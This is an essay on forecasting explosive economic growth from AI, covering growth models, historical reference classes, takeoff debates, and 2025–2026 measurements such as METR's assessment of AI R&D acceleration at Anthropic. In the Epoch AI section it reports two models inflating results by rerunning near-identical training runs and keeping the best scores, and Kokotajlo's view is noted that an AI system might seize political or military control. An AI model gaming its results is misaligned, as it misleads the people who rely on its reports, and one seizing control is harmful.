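The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* uses the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Drawing on Bouscasse and colleagues, it argues that towns and small industries grew between 1600 and 1800 but that land limited their growth. Steam power then let producers replace land with coal, and growth took off. Labor is the scarce input today, and AI could let producers replace it in the same way.

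The comparison helps explain how a long period of steady growth could end. But the essay goes too far in claiming that replacing land would have been enough by itself. Bouscasse and colleagues also needed faster productivity growth to explain the record. And British output growth only reached about 2.5% a year, because labor began to limit production once land no longer did. If machines replaced labor too, natural resources would be the main input still in short supply. The precedent therefore shows that removing a bottleneck can raise growth, but it is little help in predicting how far growth would rise this time.

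The essay suggests judging how close this is by tracking two quantities: AI's share of the economy, and labor's share of the cost of supplying AI, including chip factories, power stations and data centers. If wages were 40% of that cost, doubling everything except the workforce would raise the supply of AI by about 52%. If they were 10%, it would rise by about 87%. Both figures assume ε = 1. Many people track the growth of AI, but the essay's author knows of no serious estimate of labor's share in its supply chain. Labor's share of the whole economy has not fallen much in the 2020s.

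The essay also argues that software alone probably could not transform the economy, because AI would still need machines and buildings, which take time to accumulate. Britain likewise needed decades to build its engines, mines and railways.

### Where the models disagree

Jones and Tonetti's main scenario has growth of 2.5% in 2075, while Davidson and colleagues' simulation has a singularity within six years. Different assumptions about how hard ideas are to find explain little of this gap. With the values Jones and Tonetti use, doubling research effort makes machines about 2.6 times as productive at the tasks they already do, equivalent to an r of 1.4. In their fast scenario, r is 3.3, and both values of r are within Eth and Davidson's range.

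A larger difference is how much of the economy improves as fast as software. In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, machines get about 4% better at their tasks each year, while Tadepalli estimates about 150% a year for AI software. People who expect software to do most work will take the 150% figure as a guide to the whole economy, while those who expect AI to be one more kind of machine will prefer the 4% figure.

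The models also use different elasticities. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 applies to tasks across the economy, and Tadepalli's 0.61 to tasks within AI research, but neither comes from observing what happens when AI does most of the work. If all computer work became free, output would rise by 19% with an elasticity of 0.3 and by about 89% with 0.61. The elasticity matters most while people still do a substantial share of the tasks. If machines eventually do everything, it mainly affects how soon the explosion happens.

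For the software loop, r is the most important number, and estimates of it fall on both sides of 1. All of them come from research done mostly by people. Once AI systems do most of the research, the number of researchers could grow far faster than it ever has, and a modest change in how well they work in parallel could move r across 1 in either direction.

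## How forecasters turn past transitions into odds

Growth models show how AI could speed up the economy, but not how likely that is. Some forecasters estimate the odds from how often growth has sped up before. They treat past transitions as a reference class, a set of similar cases used as a guide to the next one. This method is also known as the outside view. Insurers use it for house fires, where they have thousands of cases, but forecasters have only two or three economy-wide jumps in growth to work from.

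Hanson made this argument in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Writing, computers and plastics never changed the economy's growth rate as farming and industry did, so he concluded that only a few very rare innovations can. The transitions to farming and industry each took less time than the economy had previously needed to double its output. If another transition resembles them, growth should speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, the range between his revised estimates for industry and farming.

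Hanson wrote that the economy would then double in a week to a month. But he also put the current doubling time at about 15 years, which gives three weeks when divided by 250 and three months when divided by 60. His range of a week to a month fits the six-year doubling time in his statistical model.

The argument has three premises: that the past transitions were real and comparable, that the next one will resemble them, and that no limit will prevent it. Hanson gave an economic reason for expecting machines to cause the next transition. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small part of a rich economy, but wages make up about two-thirds of income, so a cheap substitute for human workers would affect almost everything. In 2008 he expected that substitute to be a computer copy of a human brain.

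### Changing the clock

Two transitions in about 10,000 years suggest odds of roughly 2% a century, but this figure depends on when one starts counting. The 10,000 years begin with the arrival of farming, so the period was bound to include at least one transition. If one starts two million years ago, with Hanson's foraging era, the odds drop to 0.01% a century.

Hanson measured the length of each era in doublings of output instead of years. By his count, output doubled nine times under foraging and seven times under farming, and had already doubled ten times under industry, so another transition seemed overdue. He offered no reason why eras should last for similar numbers of doublings. The count also depends on how one values new goods. In DeLong's preferred series, which adjusts for them, world output has doubled about nine times since 1800. Without that adjustment, it has doubled about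 seven times, and another transition is not overdue.

Erdil turned this clock into probabilities in Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay he wrote for a forecasting contest. He took more exact figures from Hanson, 8.9 doublings for foraging and 7.5 for farming, and assumed that an era is equally likely to end in any doubling. Nobody knows how likely that is, so he gave more weight to values that fit the record better. Under these assumptions, the chance that the industrial era lasts at least *x* more doublings is

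(26.4/(26.4 + x))²

Here 26.4 is the total number of doublings so far, including ten in the industrial era, and the exponent is the number of past transitions. The formula gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, or about 40 years, and a median wait of about 11 doublings. Erdil also gave a median wait of seven doublings, based on a rougher assumption of a fixed 10% chance per doubling.

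With output doubling every 20 years, a century contains five doublings. The table shows how much the odds depend on the clock and the model:

| Assumption | Chance of a transition in the next century |
|---|---|
| Two transitions in two million years | 0.01% |
| Two transitions in 10,000 years | 2% |
| Doublings, if some eras last vastly longer than others | 10% |
| Doublings, with industry as the only past transition | 16% |
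| Doublings, Erdil's main model | 29% |
| Doublings, with a fixed 10% chance in each | 41% |

None of these figures is based on evidence about AI. Erdil considered the third assumption but preferred his main model, because the third allows eras too long to be physically possible. The median wait under that assumption is about 175 doublings, which would multiply output by more than 10^52. The fourth row applies if farming brought only a one-time rise in population density, as some of the archaeological evidence suggests.

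Hanson and Erdil also draw opposite conclusions from the doublings since industrialization. Hanson thinks they suggest that a transition is due. Erdil's model treats a long wait as evidence that transitions are rare, so its estimate of the chance of one in the next doubling has fallen from about 11% at the start of the industrial era to about 7% now. A transition can be overdue only if eras have a typical length, and two completed eras are too few to show that they do.

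*Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates* uses another measure of time, dividing history into phases that each last a third as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, all future phases together would last half as long as the present one. As with Kurzweil's milestones, the result depends heavily on where the historian puts the boundaries between phases.

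A reader of Erdil's essay objected that calling the two transitions "phase shifts" makes them sound like products of a single law. Erdil conceded that his essay didn't justify the term, but replied that one can't assume present growth will continue forever either. That is a fair defense of using some model, but it doesn't make the 29% figure more reliable.

### Whether AI belongs in the class

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the second premise in a long blog debate with Hanson. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepted that past cases are the best guide to problems with similar causes, especially where people tend to be too optimistic, but he thought they become unreliable when the causes change. The pace of improvement in computer chips, for example, has depended partly on how fast human engineers think. He expected progress to speed up if minds that ran a million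 times faster took over the work, whatever the old trend had been, though he did not claim to know by how much.

Hanson replied that every forecast compares new things with old ones, and that the question is which features matter. He preferred to rely on economists' work on growth, which many researchers had tested over decades, and thought Yudkowsky's concepts had no such record. But he also saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before, and that doubt applies to his forecast of a doubling time of a few weeks.

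Yudkowsky gave a good example of the problem with the precise number. Suppose the next great invention were a series of drugs that each raised people's IQ by five points. He could believe that this would shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years. Self-improving AI ought to have a much larger effect, but a forecast based only on past ratios gives about the same doubling time for both.

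Yudkowsky's own method has the opposite weakness, because it can't give odds for any particular decade. In the comments on *The Weak Inside View*, one reader pointed out that computers already helped to design chips, yet chips had not begun to improve faster, because each generation was harder to design than the last. Another complained that nobody can refute a prediction without a date. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he couldn't "magically conjure quantitative predictions out of thin air".

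Roodman defended the outside view in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, after Garfinkel doubted that one variable and a few constants could describe 10,000 years of history. Roodman cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people can forecast better by setting aside the details of their own case, but he noted that this evidence concerned the near future. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, the economist Matt Clancy doubted that growth models could extrapolate so far beyond experience. Besiroglu replied that growth had already accelerated greatly after both farming and industry. That is good evidence that growth can accelerate, but it doesn't show that a model built for 2% growth still works at 30%.

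### Sudden, slow and local

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about who would benefit from a takeoff. Hanson expected faster growth to spread through the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew everyone else. Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that one hand-coded program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

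Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this again at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, audience support for Yudkowsky fell from 45 votes to 32 and support for Hanson from 40 to 33. Hanson gained six votes relative to Yudkowsky, but 20 fewer people took a side. Hanson called the result a win, but added that contrarians usually win such debates.

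Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's view as a gradual revolution, in which people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. That describes how he thinks invention works, but he forecast rapid growth. In his 2008 scenario, output begins to double every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and it might grow a millionfold within two more years.

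Christiano proposed a measurable way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. In a slow takeoff, world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Growth during the four-year doubling would average 19% a year, more than six times the present rate. One heading in his essay is "Slower takeoff means faster progress", by which he meant that a slow takeoff would bring large economic effects sooner, before anyone had built a superintelligent machine.

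Smooth acceleration easily meets this definition. Any hyperbola with B below 2 counts as a slow takeoff, and with Roodman's value of 0.55, more than five years pass between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling. Hanson's scenario probably counts as fast, since three years of rising growth leave little time for a full four-year doubling first. By this test, Hanson, the best-known critic of sudden takeoff, forecasts a more abrupt change in output than Christiano does.

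The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to measuring a takeoff by economic output. He cares most about the point after which people can no longer prevent a disaster, and he thinks it could easily come before growth speeds up. An AI system, or a group of people using one, might gain political or military control faster than anyone could build factories. He compares this with European empires, which already ruled most of the Americas by 1700, when world output had barely begun to depart from its earlier trend.

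Christiano answered that the world total didn't show what was happening in Europe. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example, but still thought control could shift well before the shift was visible in output. If he is right, low odds of explosive growth are only weak evidence against a dangerous shift in power.

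### Growth that can't last

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks present economic growth is abnormal, though people treat it as normal. The world economy has grown at anything like its present rate for only about two centuries, a tiny part of human history, and it can't keep growing this fast for very long. At 2% a year, output in 8,200 years would be more than 10^70 times today's, or more than one present-day world economy for every atom in the galaxy.

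The arithmetic is right, but it is little help in estimating the odds for this century. If growth had to leave its current path at some point in the next 8,200 years, and every century were equally likely, the chance for this one would be about 1.2%. That change could also be a slowdown. Karnofsky's argument works better as a reply to people who demand extraordinary evidence for any break in the trend, since the trend itself is recent and temporary.

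In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky writes that if growth had not accelerated smoothly, his wider arguments would be somewhat weaker, but Hanson's growth modes would still make a growth explosion this century plausible. He thinks smooth acceleration fits the data reasonably well but is far from confident of it.

Limits might also prevent a takeoff. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, and that more efficient production usually leads people to produce more. They conclude that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. This gives us more reason to prevent such growth than to think it impossible. A limit that stopped the economy only after it had grown a thousandfold would not prevent a takeoff.

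### Philosophies of history

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future are more about history than technology. They identify three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far back forecasters should look, and whether progress tends to accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate. They say the answer to the third depends on whether innovations outpace the bottlenecks that a more complex economy creates. They put a heavy burden of proof on people who expect AI to transform society, especially those who call the transformation inevitable.

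The different clocks partly support this. Looking back two million years instead of 10,000 changes the odds by a factor of 200, and no fact about computers can settle which period is the right one to use. But anyone confident of steady growth for another century also has to defend a view of history, one that gives the last two hundred years more weight than everything before them.

Some of these views can also be tested once people express them in numbers. In the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, a reader who favored smooth acceleration proposed a contest. Each side would write down a model, fit it to history up to some date, forecast the next hundred years and repeat this for later dates. The model that gave higher probabilities to what happened would win. The reader had tried this informally and found that growth modes did worse, but no supporter of growth modes had written down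 a version that could be tested fairly.

Erdil thought the smooth model might well win such a comparison and still predict transitions poorly. He preferred to ask how likely output was to grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling had taken. The difficulty is that this has almost never happened. He counted two cases in history, and the reader counted at most one.

The reader cited figures showing that British output grew by an average of 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, far faster than in other farming societies. Erdil accepted this as evidence for a smoother change and wrote that the picture was less clear than he had thought. Such evidence can change people's views about the shape of past growth, but it can't yet show how well anyone predicts the next transition.

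### Forecasts in late 2026

Most current forecasts are about what AI will be able to do rather than about growth. O'Neill and colleagues report several. In a large 2023 survey, computer scientists gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and 50% by 2047. In a smaller 2024 survey of AI researchers, 63% expected human-level AI within 20 years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026.

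The results of such surveys depend on who answers. Fisher and Severini note that in the polls Bostrom used for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. The mix of forecasters can also vary on Metaculus, because users choose which questions to answer.

Economists' forecasts of growth remain much lower, and several put AI's total contribution over a decade at a few percent of output. O'Neill and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the two groups forecasting different things. Most economists estimate the effects of AI models like those of recent years, whereas the forecasters with the highest estimates assume machines that can replace human workers and improve themselves. Averaging the two sets of forecasts would be a mistake because they concern different kinds of AI.

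In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which is evidence about AI's ability but doesn't show how quickly the economy would respond.

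Erdil's forecasts have moved too. In an earlier interview with Patel, he guessed that AI able to replace a remote worker would arrive around 2045. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Full automation is harder than replacing a remote worker, so his forecast has moved earlier by more than the five years between the dates. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

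His contest essay shows how little of this comes from history. In it, he calculated that a median of two doublings would require evidence six times as likely if a transition were that close as if it were not, and he thought the evidence about AI came nowhere near that. The year 2040 is about 0.7 doublings away, and his historical model gives a 5% chance of a transition by then. Assuming full automation would promptly bring about a transition, raising that chance to 50% would require evidence roughly 19 times as likely if a transition were that close as if it were not.

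## Measurements of acceleration in 2025 and 2026

Only measurements of the present can provide evidence strong enough to shift odds like Erdil's. In late 2026, economy-wide growth figures look much as they did before the AI boom, but progress on some tasks inside one leading AI company has roughly doubled in speed. Both findings could be right, because a takeoff that began in AI research might take years to show up in the national accounts.

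### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for early signs that progress in computing and AI was about to make economic growth rise rapidly. He first circulated the paper in 2015, well before the current boom.

In the model described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, growth can accelerate even if invention doesn't. In a typical simulation, the number of workers is constant, machines improve by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital, such as computers, is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, machines earn a growing share of income as they improve, so the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up a growing share of it.

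A simplified version with one kind of capital shows how slowly this begins. If s is capital's share of income, k is the effective amount of capital per worker and σ is the elasticity, then

s/(1−s) is proportional to k^(1−1/σ)

With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. If capital starts with 40% of income, a tenfold increase in k raises capital's share to 51%, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 73%. If k grows 10% a year, the first tenfold increase takes 24 years, so capital's share rises by only about half a percentage point a year over that period.

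According to the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, the actual share was rising at about that pace and would have needed roughly a century to approach 100%. Information capital was also more than a century away from dominating the capital stock. The other signs gave less support for a singularity. Productivity and wage growth were slowing, prices of capital goods other than computers were falling only slowly, and the capital stock was shrinking relative to output. Overcoming Bias counts four of the six predictions as failures, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

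That was a reasonable reading of the economy at the time, but the century-long waits come from extending straight lines, which assumes that nothing will speed up. A commenter on the forum post objected that Nordhaus had relatively little data, mostly from a short period. One of the failures may not count against a singularity, because Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. If machines did most of the work and kept improving, each unit of capital would produce more, and capital would shrink relative to output.

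### The Stanford tracker

Researchers at Stanford made that last point when they chose indicators for a takeoff tracker, which they update every month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds other measures, for a total of 12. In mid-2026 they read as follows:

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
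| Mild | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
| Contradictory | None |

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to past data, typically from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the way good and bad spells tend to persist. It then simulates many possible later values and compares the latest year's average with them. An average in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one in the next 15% as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence.

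The lab centers the simulations on the trend's level in 2010 instead of extending the trend, so an indicator that was already rising before 2020 can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise. The lab did this on purpose, because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. But both strong readings are continuations of old trends, so neither is evidence of a change since AI began to spread. Three of the other ten indicators give mild evidence, and two would be expected to fall in the top 20% by chance alone. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present."

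Some of the neutral indicators might move before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. The lab tracks this with the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. The yield is high, but not clearly outside its historical range. Heavy government borrowing can also raise it, so a further increase would be ambiguous.

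Another indicator is the share of electronics spending that pays for capital instead of labor, counted through the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without human work. *Explosive growth from substitution* called for a similar measure, labor's share of the cost of supplying AI. Capital's share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, which is evidence that the robot-building loop in the growth models has not started.

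### Output, productivity and adoption

The International Monetary Fund puts world economic growth in 2025 at a little over 3%. US output grew by about 2%. Official figures show that US output per hour has recently risen by 2% to 3% a year, which is normal for the period since the Second World War. These rates are all far below the 30% a year that forecasters call explosive.

They would also be slow to show a smooth acceleration. With Roodman's B of 0.55, growth takes a decade to rise from 3% to 3.6%, and an ordinary boom could produce the same rise. Recoveries can cause false alarms. US output grew by about 6% in 2021 because it had fallen the year before.

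A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. If AI saved each daily user a tenth of their working time, output per hour would rise by about 1.6% in total. Spread over three years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation in productivity growth.

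Adoption figures are weak evidence of whether AI is profitable. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The gains could still grow, as they did with electric motors, which supplied more than half of factory power before productivity surged.

### Revenue from a small industry

AI revenue is growing much faster than AI use. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026.

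This apparent acceleration may only reflect the faster-growing company's rising share of the total, a problem that also arises when adding up countries that industrialized at different times. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If Anthropic starts with a quarter of the total and OpenAI, growing 3.5-fold a year, has the rest, their combined revenue grows about 5-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second, even though neither company has sped up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total.

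Even growth this fast barely affects world output while the industry is small. If an industry starts at a thousandth of world output and triples every year while everything else grows by 3%, world output grows by 3.2%, 3.6%, 4.7% and 7.8% in the next four years. Economists would probably notice something unusual in the third year and be sure of it in the fourth. The real effect would be smaller at first, because some AI revenue replaces other spending, and revenue also includes the cost of chips and electricity that other companies supply.

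### Twice the speed at Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. A small METR team spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen staff and examining internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

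The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

| Method | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

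METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

It is hard to tell a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress using a single year of data. If Anthropic had made one leap worth eleven months of ordinary progress and otherwise continued at its old rate, the year's average would also be 1.9 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper line. Another year of data would be a better test.

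METR guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

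Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues had listed the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the debate, so the public report leaves out some of the numbers that economists most need. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

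### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through better methods and more computing. Suppose methods normally supply two-thirds of the progress. If computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of the researchers' speed, so researchers must work about six times as fast to achieve that 2.5-fold improvement.

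Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. The result is sensitive to the assumption that researchers and experiments matter equally, which makes progress rise with the square root of researchers' speed. If progress rose with the 0.7 power instead, a speed-up of less than four times would be enough at the start.

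The self-sustaining loop described by Cunningham and colleagues needs research productivity to rise by about 15% for each point on the capabilities index. The twelvefold gain meets that condition only if the models behind it had gained fewer than about 18 points. Anthropic's public models had gained 16 points by mid-2026, and its unreleased models were further ahead, so the condition may or may not have been met.

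Even above the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others. As with Jones's weak links, the parts that AI can't speed up would then hold back the rest. One year of faster progress could be either a spurt or the start of an explosion.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thought the company had already reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, found it plausible that the mid-July models had passed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what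 it expected from future models.

The assessment surprised some of the forecasters who had expected the fastest progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The missed forecast is a good reason to change their model, but much of this revision depends on one company's data.

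### AI research without people

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do research by itself. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new training method. For comparison, it used a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method.

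On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal running times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points, even if the method has no effect.

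Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training but still didn't fully match its results, so the idea was difficult to carry out as well as to think of. One training method is a small sample, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

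These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where AI works alongside people. If AI did 90% of a researcher's work almost instantly, the researcher could finish ten times as many projects, but AI alone could not finish any project that needed the other 10%. The models at Anthropic were also newer, and some were unreleased.

A high score on Epoch AI's capabilities index doesn't mean that a model can do Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from that work, and none met the standard, including the two with the highest index scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models answer nearly every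 question on a test correctly, their scores can't show further progress.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics has already had the kind of steep rise that forecasters expect elsewhere. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, proving that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about a century of nonstop work for one agent.

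In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow notes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

In November, another OpenAI proof settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Andreas Maier reports in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (November 2026) that the number of steps grows as the 2.25th power of the matrix's width. The best method known in 2024 had an exponent of about 2.371, down from 2.376 in 1990 and 2.807 in 1969. At the average pace from 1990 to 2024, the drop to 2.25 would have taken more than 800 years, but at the average pace from 1969 to 2024 it would have taken only about 15. OpenAI also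 proved that no method can do better, so the series ends at 2.25.

AI could advance so quickly in formal proof partly because a computer can check a proof line by line. Thousands of agents can try different approaches and discard the failures without waiting for a person to judge them. Computers can also check software to some extent, but they are much less able to check a new drug or a business plan. The results are good evidence that AI can make rapid progress where a computer can check the work, and weaker evidence about other work. Since proofs are a tiny part of the economy, even this rise has no visible effect on economic output.

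### Memory chips and local votes

An explosion that depends on new hardware faces visible bottlenecks, such as memory supply. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and existing AI orders take up about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity ("New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027", Android Authority, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. If AI took the rest of the capacity too, its memory supply would only double. Further growth would require new factories or better chips.

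Data centers also need land and power. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data center construction on the November 3, 2026 ballot. "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that voters sided against the industry almost every time. Companies can build elsewhere, so these votes will probably delay construction and raise its cost before they limit the total amount built.

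A chip shortage alone is poor evidence either way, since it shows both that demand is growing quickly and that supply isn't keeping up. Production is more informative. If chip output stays on its old trend while prices rise, the bottleneck remains, but if output grows faster each year, people are removing it.

### What would count as a takeoff

The delays and thresholds in this table are rough judgments based on how each measure works:

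| Measure | Likely delay | Evidence for a takeoff | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress inside AI companies | Months | The speed-up keeps growing without extra computing | Progress returns to its old rate |
| Tests of AI research without people | Months | AI repeatedly matches new human inventions it hasn't seen | Results stall while benchmark scores rise |
| AI revenue | About a year | Growth rates rise within individual companies | Only the mix of companies changes |
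| Chip and electricity production | One to several years | Output grows faster each year | Prices rise but output doesn't |
| Capital's share of electronics costs | Several years | A steady rise towards 100% | No change |
| World output and productivity | Three years or more after AI revenue takes off | Growth above 5% for several years, not just after a recession | Growth stays near 3% |

The measures that would show acceleration earliest are also the easiest to misread, because they cover few companies and narrow tasks, and much of the best data is secret. World output covers the whole economy, but a fast takeoff would be well under way by the time it showed up clearly in that figure.

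Several measures together would help separate the main theories. If progress inside AI companies stayed at twice its old rate for five years while AI revenue leveled off and world growth remained near 3%, Jones's weak links would be the most likely explanation. If revenue, chip production and electricity generation all began to grow faster within a year or two of the change at Anthropic, the feedback loops in Davidson's models would look much more plausible, even if world output had not yet changed.
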